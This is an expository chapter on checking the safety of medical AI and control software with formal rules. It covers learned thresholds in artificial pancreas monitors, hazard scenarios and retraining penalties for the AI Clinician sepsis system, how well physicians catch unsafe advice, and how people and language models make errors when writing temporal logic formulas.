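### Expert rules with learned thresholds

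An expert can also decide what a rule should say and leave its number to data. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built a monitor that checks each command on its way from the controller to the pump. The rules came from a hazard analysis:

1. Name the harms, here the complications of low and high glucose.
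2. Choose what to monitor. The team chose glucose, insulin on board (insulin already given that is still active), and whether each is rising or falling.
3. Combine these conditions with the four possible commands: increase, decrease, stop or keep the insulin rate.
4. Mark the combinations that could lead to harm.

The result was twelve rules. In the first, *iob* stands for insulin on board:

G ( ( g > target ∧ g rising ∧ iob falling ∧ iob < β ) → ¬decrease )

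If glucose is above target and still rising, and little active insulin remains, the controller must not cut the insulin rate. An expert can see that this rule is sensible without knowing the exact threshold for "little", β, which comes from the data.

To get examples of harm, Zhou and colleagues planted faults in two controllers, for instance by freezing a value or setting it to its maximum. They simulated 882 faults for each of 20 virtual patients, over about 12 hours without meals or exercise. Software then fitted each threshold so that the rule covered every hazardous trace with as little room to spare as possible. If cutting insulin had led to harm with 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 units on board, β would end up near 1.1. The penalty for a margin *r* between the threshold and a trace is

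e⁻ʳ + r − 1 / ( 1 + e⁻²ʳ )

The penalty is about 5.4 for missing a hazardous trace by 2 and about 1.2 for leaving a margin of 2. The fit therefore tends to produce cautious thresholds, but one unusual trace can shift a threshold a long way.

The team compared this monitor with two others. One used fixed limits from medical guidelines, such as 70 and 180 for glucose, and the other used the twelve rules without learned thresholds. The F1 score combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

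| Simulator | Monitor | False alarms | Missed hazards | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym | Guideline limits | 2% | 32% | 0.73 |
| Glucosym | Twelve rules, thresholds not learned | 1% | 21% | 0.84 |
| Glucosym | Twelve rules, learned thresholds | under 1% | under 1% | 0.97 |
| UVA/Padova | Guideline limits | 99% | 0% | 0.41 |
| UVA/Padova | Twelve rules, thresholds not learned | 5% | under 1% | 0.87 |
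| UVA/Padova | Twelve rules, learned thresholds | under 1% | 2% | 0.98 |

The experts' choice of rules accounts for much of the improvement. On Glucosym, changing from guideline limits to the twelve rules added 0.11 to the score, and learning the thresholds added another 0.13. On UVA/Padova, the rules added 0.46 and the thresholds 0.11. The guideline monitor was a weak baseline because guidelines set goals for a patient's glucose, while the monitor had to predict hours ahead whether a command would cause harm. The comparison doesn't show how well the twelve rules would work if a clinician had carefully chosen their thresholds.

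Thresholds learned from data can be fitted to one person, which no general guideline can do. For three virtual patients, thresholds learned from other people missed 21% to 28% of hazards, compared with at most 2% for thresholds learned from the patient's own simulations. The monitor that used learned thresholds gave about two hours' warning on average. When allowed to replace dangerous commands, it prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones.

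The table gives the false-alarm rate per reading. A 12-hour simulation has 150 readings, so the rate might seem worse to a patient than it looks in the table. Among simulations with no hazard, 10% to 12% had a false alarm.

A learned threshold is also harder to justify. A clinician can justify a glucose floor of 70 by what happens to people below it, but the only justification for a β of 1.1 is that it separated harmful commands from harmless ones in these simulations. When the team learned thresholds from runs without faults, the monitor missed a hazard in 9% of simulations. The learned values therefore depend on which faults the team chose to simulate. They may also work poorly after meals, because the simulations didn't include any.

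The learned thresholds still depend on numbers set by experts. The software needed traces labelled as hazardous or not, and Zhou and colleagues labelled them using a published risk score that is almost the same at a glucose of 70 mg/dL as at 180 mg/dL. They marked an hour as hazardous if its average score was above a fixed cut-off and still rising. For steady glucose, the cut-offs correspond to about 77 and 187 mg/dL. If those cut-offs are wrong for a patient, the learned thresholds will be wrong too.

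*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to forecast a range for the patient's glucose, but takes the limits from medical guidelines. If the forecast is 60 to 80, the robustness value for a floor of 70 lies between −10 and +10. The controller acts on the worse value, −10, and cuts the background insulin to 80%. If the worse value is below −20, meaning that glucose could be under 50, the controller stops the background insulin. A clinician can check these limits without examining the network, although a poor forecast can still lead to the wrong dose.

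### From simulated to real patients

Engineers can replay a violation found in simulation, just as they can replay a model checker's counterexample. If the simulation loop contains the real control software, that software would make the same faulty decision again if it received the same readings. However, a real patient may never produce those readings.

Finding no violation is weaker evidence about the controller than finding one, because the search may have missed a violation or the simulator may be unable to produce it. The version of the Dalla Man model that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used does not include exercise, so no search algorithm could use it to find low blood glucose caused by an evening run. A better patient model might make such cases detectable.

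Simulated patients may also be easier to treat than real ones. Zhou and Ren (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, used their simulator to reproduce the glucose records of patients from a six-month clinical trial. Two controllers kept simulated glucose in a safe range 93.49% and 79.46% of the time, compared with 66.18% in the trial. Some of the difference may come from better control and some from the simulator leaving out things that disrupt glucose in daily life. To separate the two, researchers would have to run the same controller in the simulator and on the patients it simulates.

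## Expert safety rules tested on patient records

Hospital records include interruptions, mistakes and unusual patients that a simulator may leave out. Researchers can search these records for decisions that broke an expert's rule and compare them with what a learned policy would have recommended at the same moments. The fullest example concerns the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* because they believed that doctors' usual dosing was suboptimal and harmed some patients.

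The developers at Imperial College London later worked with safety engineers. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two of the researchers explain that a safety review identified the system's lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard.

### Four hazardous scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) set out to define such decisions. Experts did not agree on the limits of safe sepsis treatment, and no simulator was good enough to find them. The team therefore started from four possible errors, giving too little or too much of either treatment. Clinicians used their own judgment and published research to turn these errors into scenarios, which they refined over several rounds. The scenarios could use only measurements in the records.

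The records came from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, and gave 984,269 decision points. In the table, "pressure" is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Scenario | Patient at risk | Hazardous action | Decision points at risk | Clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
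| A | Pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose, over 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (about 54%) |
| D | Pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

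### Scenario A as a formula

Festor and colleagues did not use temporal logic. They described each scenario as a condition on a patient's measurements and doses at one decision point, and counted how often it was true. The formula below expresses a ban on scenario A. It is this text's own translation, not part of the study:

G ( pressure < 55 → ( vasopressor > 0 ∨ fluid > 20 ) )

where ∨ means "or". At about 97% of decision points, pressure is not below 55 and the rule holds vacuously. The 53.7% is therefore more informative than the share of all decision points that break the rule, which is only 1.6%.

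The harm that Festor and colleagues had in mind was *sustained* low pressure without treatment, but a single decision breaks this formula. Let *untreated* be true when pressure is below 55 and the patient gets no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour. A rule closer to the medical concern is

G ( untreated → X ¬untreated )

This rule allows one such decision but not two in a row. Researchers could check doctors' past decisions against it, but they can't tell from the records whether the AI Clinician would obey it. The recorded blood pressure reflects what the doctor did, and the AI's first recommendation might have led to a different pressure by the next step.

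### Why clinicians broke the rules

Some of the violations may be clinician errors. Festor and colleagues mention time pressure and limited resources as possible causes. In scenario B, violations were more common among sicker patients, who may have needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake.

In other cases the doctor may have had a reason not recorded in the database. Doctors may stop treating low blood pressure in a dying patient, and the team expects that some of these patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. After some brain haemorrhages, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high because the arteries supplying the brain have narrowed.

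The rules may also be too broad. Festor and colleagues trained software to predict which decisions would break each rule, then examined which measurements it relied on. In scenario A, violations were associated with less organ failure and lower lactate. The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the rule needs another condition, such as raised lactate. But busy doctors might also overlook low blood pressure in patients who look well, which would produce the same pattern.

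The violation rates can't distinguish errors from justified exceptions, partly because they depend on how each group is defined. Few patients with high pressure are on the highest vasopressor dose, which keeps the rate for B low. The patients in D had accumulated over 10 litres of fluid, so many of them probably had doctors who favoured large doses. To tell errors from exceptions, someone would have to read the notes for a sample of cases. The study did not compare patient outcomes after hazardous decisions with those after other decisions.

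### Why the cut-offs varied

Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure, and even randomised trials have not settled which pressure to aim for. Festor and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between doctors and the AI Clinician over a range of cut-offs. The AI recommended fewer hazardous actions in scenarios A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. A doctor who would set the cut-off at 60 instead of 55 can still use this comparison. But a hard limit has to be set at one number, and varying the cut-off doesn't show which number is medically right.

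Their statistical test divides the difference between the two violation rates by its expected random variation:

z = ( p_AI − p_doctors ) / √( 2p(1 − p) / N )

*N* is the number of decision points at risk and *p* is the average of the two rates. Scenario C has only 661 such points. With *p* near 0.54, the denominator is about 0.027, so a difference of less than about 5 percentage points would not be significant. The test assumes independent samples, but the AI and the doctors faced the same patients, and successive decisions about one patient tend to be similar, so the significance levels are approximate.

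### Retraining with a penalty

The original AI Clinician learned from a reward for each patient alive after 90 days and a penalty for each death. The team added a 30-point penalty whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios, and retrained the system. They chose 30 by trial and error as the amount needed to change the policy.

| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points |
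|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The clinicians' hazardous decisions in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the study's total. Some decisions match two scenarios, which could explain the gap, but a difference of exactly 1,000 may also be a typing error. With the higher total, the retrained system would have made 16% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, instead of the reported 12%.

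Retraining removed only 1,150 of the original system's 20,079 hazardous recommendations, or about 6%. The size of the penalty helps explain this. On Komorowski's original scale, total reward ranges from −100 to +100. If death scores −100 and survival +100, the 30-point penalty equals a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. A larger estimated benefit outweighs the penalty, and in scenario A the estimate is especially likely to be wrong. Doctors more often withheld treatment from patients with less organ failure, who were more likely to survive anyway, so the records can make withholding treatment look beneficial.

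Grouping patients may also weaken the penalty. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) describe a model that sorts similar patients into 750 groups, called states, and gives everyone in a group the same recommendation, in their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. If the retrained version kept these groups, and one in ten patients in a group had pressure below 55, the penalty for withholding treatment would average only 3 points across that group.

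Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining made the system safer without substantially reducing its performance. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, and they note that adding penalties necessarily lowers the score. But these values are weak evidence about survival. On a scale where death is −100 and survival is +100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost all patients survive. The clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half survive, but in the data behind the original system, 77.5% of patients survived under their doctors' care.

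### What a ban would guarantee and cost

The researchers call the scenarios "unquestionably dangerous" in their blog post, but they penalised them instead of banning them. A shield could enforce a ban by checking each recommendation against the patient's measurements. If the measurements were correct, the shield would be guaranteed to cut the number of hazardous recommendations from 18,929 to zero. Like the pump's lockout, it would not cover doses that staff choose themselves.

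The shield would always have a permitted action. Like ICU-Sepsis, the AI Clinician has 25 actions (five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels). Assume that the limits in the scenarios match the boundaries between levels:

- **Low pressure:** scenario C removes the five combinations without fluid. Scenario A removes one more, a little fluid with no vasopressor, which leaves 19.
- **High pressure:** scenario B removes five combinations and D removes five. One combination is in both sets, which leaves 16.

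No patient can have low and high pressure at once, so these are the worst cases.

A ban on scenario A could still conflict with a limit the system already has. Komorowski and colleagues allowed it to recommend only actions that doctors had taken relatively often in similar patients. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. The limit excludes rare doses but does not protect patients in scenario A, where the hazardous action was the most common choice. If withholding treatment were the only common action in some state, the limit and the ban would together leave the system nothing to recommend.

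A ban would mainly harm patients who need an exception, such as someone with a brain haemorrhage whose doctors want a high blood pressure. This harm is smaller when the system only advises doctors, who can ignore bad advice, than when it gives the drugs itself. A ban might also reduce survival. Tools such as COOL-MC could estimate the reduction, but the estimate would depend on the same records that can make withholding treatment look beneficial.

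Scenario B seems the better candidate for a ban, because doctors rarely broke the rule and could enter the main exceptions in advance. If *high_target* is true when a doctor has asked for high pressure, the rule is

G ( ( pressure > 95 ∧ ¬high_target ) → vasopressor ≤ 0.65 )

Scenario A needs more work before its rule becomes a ban. Doctors broke the rule in over half the cases, and until someone knows why, a ban could block as many sound decisions as dangerous ones.

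Other studies separate safety from reward in different ways. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a safety cost based mainly on blood lactate, because the reward alone may not penalise dangerous states enough. Reporting cost and reward separately prevents a high reward from hiding safety violations. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) compares three algorithms, one of which has constraints on the ventilator settings it can choose. The three offered different trade-offs between safety and performance.

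### Sudden changes of dose

A sudden change in vasopressor dose can also be dangerous. A drop can make blood pressure collapse, while a rise can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues studied this hazard in a neural network trained on MIMIC-III.

Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers began with a hazard analysis, using five guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to ask how vasopressor treatment could go wrong. They identified no hazard for "early", because doctors are still studying whether to start vasopressors sooner. They identified six hazards for the other four guidewords, including a missing dose, the wrong drug and a sudden change of dose. They then traced the sudden change back through the steps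 of treatment and found 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and an unsuitable reward.

They set the limit at a change of 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive doses. The network's five vasopressor levels have median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A change from the lowest non-zero level to the highest is 0.746, which is just within the limit. The rule therefore forbids only jumps between no vasopressor and the highest level. In temporal logic, again in this text's own translation, it is

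G ¬( ( none ∧ X highest ) ∨ ( highest ∧ X none ) )

The network broke this limit far more often than doctors did, so the team redesigned it. They gave it the change from the previous dose as an extra input, and added a penalty to its training:

λ₂ · max( |change| − 0.75, 0 )

For the median doses, a forbidden jump exceeds the limit by only 0.036, so the strength of the penalty depends almost entirely on the weight λ₂.

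| Policy | Patients with a forbidden jump (of 2,160) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original network | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned network | 170 (8%) |

The redesign clearly helped, but the team made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. They required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and consider 8% close enough, although it is nearly three times the doctors' rate.

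A ban would have reduced the 170 to zero and always left at least 20 of the 25 actions available. But if each step lasts four hours, as in the original AI Clinician, the ban would also make a patient whose blood pressure suddenly collapses wait four hours for the highest dose.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Jia and colleagues meant their network to assist doctors, who would choose a dose, see the network's recommendation and then make the final decision. If doctors caught every dangerous recommendation, a hard limit would add little. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 intensive-care physicians would catch unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each physician saw six patients, four with safe recommendations and two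 with unsafe ones. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real system gives bad advice.

"Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose, as in the 2022 study. In one case, the advice was to increase the vasopressor sharply for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Nobody knows the correct doses for sepsis, so the team designed unsafe advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensivists validated it.

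These labels are more convincing than those in the records study because the panel could judge a whole case, including the patient's history. But agreement on a few extreme cases doesn't establish a cut-off for other patients. The physicians in the experiment chose widely different doses when given the same information.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. The figure rises to 92% if it includes those who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. When the nurse argued against the physician's decision, two junior physicians switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

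Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which matters more when unsafe advice is rare. Suppose 19 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, about the rate for the retrained AI Clinician. At the rates in the experiment, physicians would stop about 16 of those 19 and about 285 safe ones. They might also become less alert in real use, because unsafe recommendations would be rarer than in the experiment, where they made up a third of the total.

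### Limits of retrospective records

Researchers can estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy recommends. Critics of the AI Clinician found that, by this method, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the method then counts only patients who received neither treatment, and that these patients tend to be the healthiest. They say the same bias doesn't explain their own system's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. But the never-treat policy would break the rule for scenario A every time the rule applied, so researchers need to check safety rules directly even when a policy's estimated value is high.

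Records can also distort the order of events. Researchers usually divide them into equal time steps and combine the data within each step. If a patient's pressure is 45 for one hour and 65 for the next three, the four-hour average is 60, so scenario A doesn't apply. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their four-hour steps were "quite coarse".

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured such distortions in the records of intensive-care patients on insulin. In over 70% of cases where a glucose measurement and the insulin adjustment it prompted fell in the same time step, the processed record put the adjustment first. The rate could differ for blood pressure, which staff measure more often.

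They then trained learning algorithms on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients. With four-hour steps, every resulting policy did worse than the one that had generated the data. Evaluation on the processed records did not reveal this, because it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The simulation may exaggerate the effect, because it set the times between decisions at random, whereas doctors tend to act sooner when a patient gets worse.

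Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies that trained treatment policies on existing medical data. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records, two used simulations, and three included a prospective trial with patients.

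## How well people and language models write and check formulas

A physician knows how far apart opioid doses should be, but an engineer usually writes the formula, and the physician then has to confirm that it matches the intended limit. A model checker can't confirm this, because it checks whatever formula it receives. Researchers have tested how well people write and judge formulas and, more recently, how well language models translate English into logic.

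### Judging a formula

Papers on temporal logic often claim that people can easily interpret it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims without testing them on people. They then asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved.

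Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a pool of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and an STL specification, and there were three possible answers:

- Valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- Invalid: no plan can satisfy the specification.
- Invalid: some plan satisfies the specification but loses the game.

The specification F[0,15] flag ∧ F[16,30] home requires a robot to reach the flag within 15 steps and be home at some point between steps 16 and 30. A safe route satisfies it, but so does a route past a red robot, so the specification allows a loss.

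Participants gave 13.6 correct answers on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have given about 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For a hard limit, wrongly accepting a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. A physician who imagines one run with well-spaced doses may approve a formula that also permits an overdose.

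The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither the English nor the trees significantly improved accuracy over the formulas, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only reason for the mistakes. Longer specifications weren't significantly harder, although the longest had only 49 symbols.

People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were also highly confident whether their answers were right or wrong. This group had only 13 participants, so the finding is tentative.

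The game was new to everyone, whereas a physician checking a dosing rule knows the subject, which could help or lead to mistakes. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Rick Vinter and others on people trained in Z, another specification language. When a formula referred to real-world things, these people tended to rely on everyday reasoning instead of the logic.

### Making people find examples

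In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to produce examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without going near an opponent. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" directly, while everyone else first had to draw paths for the robot. They needed three paths that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". For half of the people who drew paths, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

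| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 or 10 percentage points. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

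Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, the paths drawn for wrong answers satisfied it more often than those drawn for right answers. People may have drawn three winning paths and concluded that the specification was safe, when a single losing path would have refuted it. One participant used a better method and imagined that the robot wanted to get caught, then checked whether the rules would stop it.

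### Misconceptions about LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which mistakes people make with LTL and why. First, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. The team then used the questions that exposed the most confusion in surveys of 57 more students and 29 researchers who had already used LTL. Another 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

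Participants did three tasks: writing a formula for an English sentence, describing a formula in English, and deciding whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Writing was the hardest. The researchers got 28% of their formulas wrong, and both groups of students got 47% wrong. The researchers got 15% of their descriptions wrong, and the students got 23% to 24% wrong.

One sentence to translate said that red is on exactly once, at the first step or any later one. A common wrong answer was

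F ( red ∧ X G ¬red )

This requires red to be on at some step and off for ever after. But it says nothing about earlier steps, so red could go on and off a hundred times first. The formula describes the *last* time red is on. A correct version is

¬red U ( red ∧ X G ¬red )

which keeps red off until its only appearance. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this mistake. If *red* stood for a loading dose that a patient should receive exactly once, the wrong formula would permit any number of them.

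Another error came from the name of an operator. The students used Electrum, a language that at the time wrote X as "after". To say that whenever red is on, it goes off at the next step and on again at the step after that, one student wrote:

always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)

In English, "after" connects two events. In Electrum it applied only to what followed it, and the software treated the spaces before it as "and". The formula therefore meant

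G ( red ∧ X ¬red ∧ ¬red ∧ X red )

which requires red to be on and off at the same time. Electrum accepted the syntax, although a consistency check would have exposed the contradiction. The students' next course used the name "next_state" instead, and the developers of the related language Alloy agreed to stop treating a space within a line as "and".

The most common writing error was leaving out a G. Without its G, the lockout formula becomes dose → X ( ¬dose W expired ), which applies the lockout only after a dose at the first step. Many people also misread U. Some forgot that its second part must eventually happen. Others thought its first part must then become false, so they would read ¬dose U expired as requiring a dose as soon as the timer runs out.

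The follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected more than 3,000 answers in five surveys, some of which also covered a version of LTL for runs that end.

| Group | Wrong when writing | Wrong when describing | Wrong when matching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK computer science students, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
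| UK computer science students, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| Symposium on temporal logic | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| US engineering course, before the lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| US engineering course, after the lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The questions differed between surveys, and the symposium's attendees had less time and no preparatory lesson, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups. Within each group, however, writing formulas was the hardest task and matching traces the easiest. The "exactly once" mistake also recurred in 14 people's answers.

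The same researchers used these findings to build the LTL Tutor, an online training tool that targets known mistakes. The 2024 paper doesn't test whether people write better formulas after using it. A related talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), *Eventually, Understanding*, opens with two readings of x U y, one of which wrongly requires x to become false when y becomes true.

### Language models as translators

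A language model can translate ordinary English into a formula in seconds, without the forms and menus that other tools need. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from seven real software documents. Each prompt included two worked examples. Every model translated every requirement five times, and the researchers graded the resulting 450 formulas by hand.

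On a first attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. At least one of the five attempts was right for 87% to 93% of requirements, depending on the model. But the extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right, which people found hard in the grid game.

Almost none of the errors were in syntax:

| Error | Times found |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
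| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is broken | 23 |
| A temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| A proposition is defined but never used | 12 |
| Other errors of logic or wording | 21 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

Two of these 137 errors were syntax errors, which software can detect automatically. The grading was strict in some ways, since an unused or negatively worded proposition could make an answer count as wrong even if the formula behaved correctly. The accuracy figures also depend heavily on which requirements the researchers chose, because there were only 15.

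The hardest requirement looked simple. It allowed manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong translation, with the conditions renamed, was

G ( ( automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2 ) → X override_allowed )

This permits override in normal operation but never forbids it. If either condition holds, the left side of the arrow is false and the formula is satisfied whatever happens to the override. The prohibition needs its own formula:

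G ( ( condition1 ∨ condition2 ) → ¬override_allowed )

Only 17% of first attempts were right, and four of the six models failed on all five attempts. Medical limits often have the same form. For example, "The patient may have a dose except during the lockout" could become a formula that allows doses after the lockout but does not forbid them during it.

Another difficult requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and that others may only listen. The models often encoded only one of these two rules. Every attempt succeeded on a requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened. That requirement had more parts, but each corresponded directly to a piece of the formula.

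*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses 112 requirements from two aerospace systems to examine similar failures. In one of its examples, GPT-4o, an older model, treats "unless" as a simple "if not" when it means "until". For a pump, the sentence could be "After an alarm, the pump stays off unless a nurse restarts it". Suppose *restart* is true only at the moment when the nurse presses the button. Two possible translations are

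G ( alarm → ( off W restart ) )

G ( alarm → ( ¬restart → off ) )

The W formula requires the pump to stay off until the restart. The other formula requires it to be off only at the moment of the alarm, so the pump could start again by itself one step later.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but a lower error rate wouldn't show which formulas are wrong.

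### From NICE guidelines to executable rules

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes its clinical guidelines as ordinary text. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programs, which a computer can run. These programs consist mostly of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Answer set programming has no built-in temporal operators.

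The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then defined the relations between them (such as "the patient has" or "offer"), and finally wrote the rules. Each prompt contained six worked examples. The model produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer, all syntactically valid. Without worked examples, it did not produce a valid program.

Three clinicians independently reviewed each rule alongside the original recommendation and a version of the rule in restricted English. They judged most translations correct, with better results for pancreatic cancer, the source of all the worked examples. The most common error was an omission, such as dropping the word "urgent" or recommending surveillance without stating what for, and invented content was rare.

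Recommendations about order caused particular trouble. One was to offer a certain CT scan before draining the bile duct. The model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. In temporal logic, this is the precedence pattern:

¬drain W scan_offered

A rule without *drain* can recommend the scan, but it can't stop someone from draining the duct first.

The team also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by cancer specialists. On average, 89% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have made. Most errors came from extracting facts about each patient, not from the rules. The 20 cases used only about 64% of the rules, so the test could not reveal mistakes in the rest.

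The three clinicians agreed with one another fairly well, but that doesn't show they caught every error. They could all have missed the same omission, especially if the English version of the rule sounded natural. The researchers could have measured how many errors clinicians catch by planting some faulty rules among the others.

### Example traces

Matching traces was the easiest task in the LTL surveys. An expert's task can be even easier, as with the two glucose dips, because software evaluates the formula and the expert only judges the behaviour.

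Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study had to understand the specification and invent the traces themselves, so the negative result doesn't rule out showing people traces that software has chosen. Hurley and colleagues suggest choosing STL traces with robustness values close to zero, because these barely satisfy the formula and may reveal cases that the expert would reject.

Some tools already generate examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which displays example signals for a formula so that users can check whether it means what they intended. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it helpful even though they already knew logic, but this is their own impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

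The choice of traces matters more than their number. A hundred traces with well-spaced doses would tell a physician nothing about whether the lockout formula forbids early ones. If an engineer is unsure between two formulas, A and B, a solver can search for a trace that satisfies

A ∧ ¬B

and then for one that satisfies B ∧ ¬A. For the two "exactly once" formulas above, it could return a trace in which red is on at steps 1 and 3 only. The expert's answer then settles which formula is wrong.

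### Back-translation

In back-translation, someone translates the formula back into English and the expert compares the result with the original limit. The clinicians did roughly this with the NICE rules. The method calls for caution because, in the grid-game experiment, people who read the specifications in English did no better than people who read the symbols. Human translators also make mistakes, and even the researchers in the 2022 survey described 15% of formulas wrongly.

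An accurate translation can still hide a gap in the formula. The faulty lockout rule might translate to "whenever the lockout is over, the patient may have a dose". A physician would probably agree with that sentence without noticing that it doesn't forbid anything. The translation is more useful if it also states what the formula doesn't restrict, for example "doses during the lockout are not restricted".

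Language models add another risk when they explain their own formulas, as each model did in Newcomb and Ochoa's study. The explanation can help a reader follow the formula, but a model that has seen the original requirement might repeat what the formula was supposed to mean instead of what it does mean. Using a fixed template, or a separate model that sees only the formula, avoids this risk.

### Independent double encoding

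Two engineers can agree on the propositions, write the formula separately and compare the results with software. For LTL, the software can decide whether two formulas are equivalent, even if they are written differently. If they aren't equivalent, it can produce a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, and the expert can judge whether that trace should be allowed.

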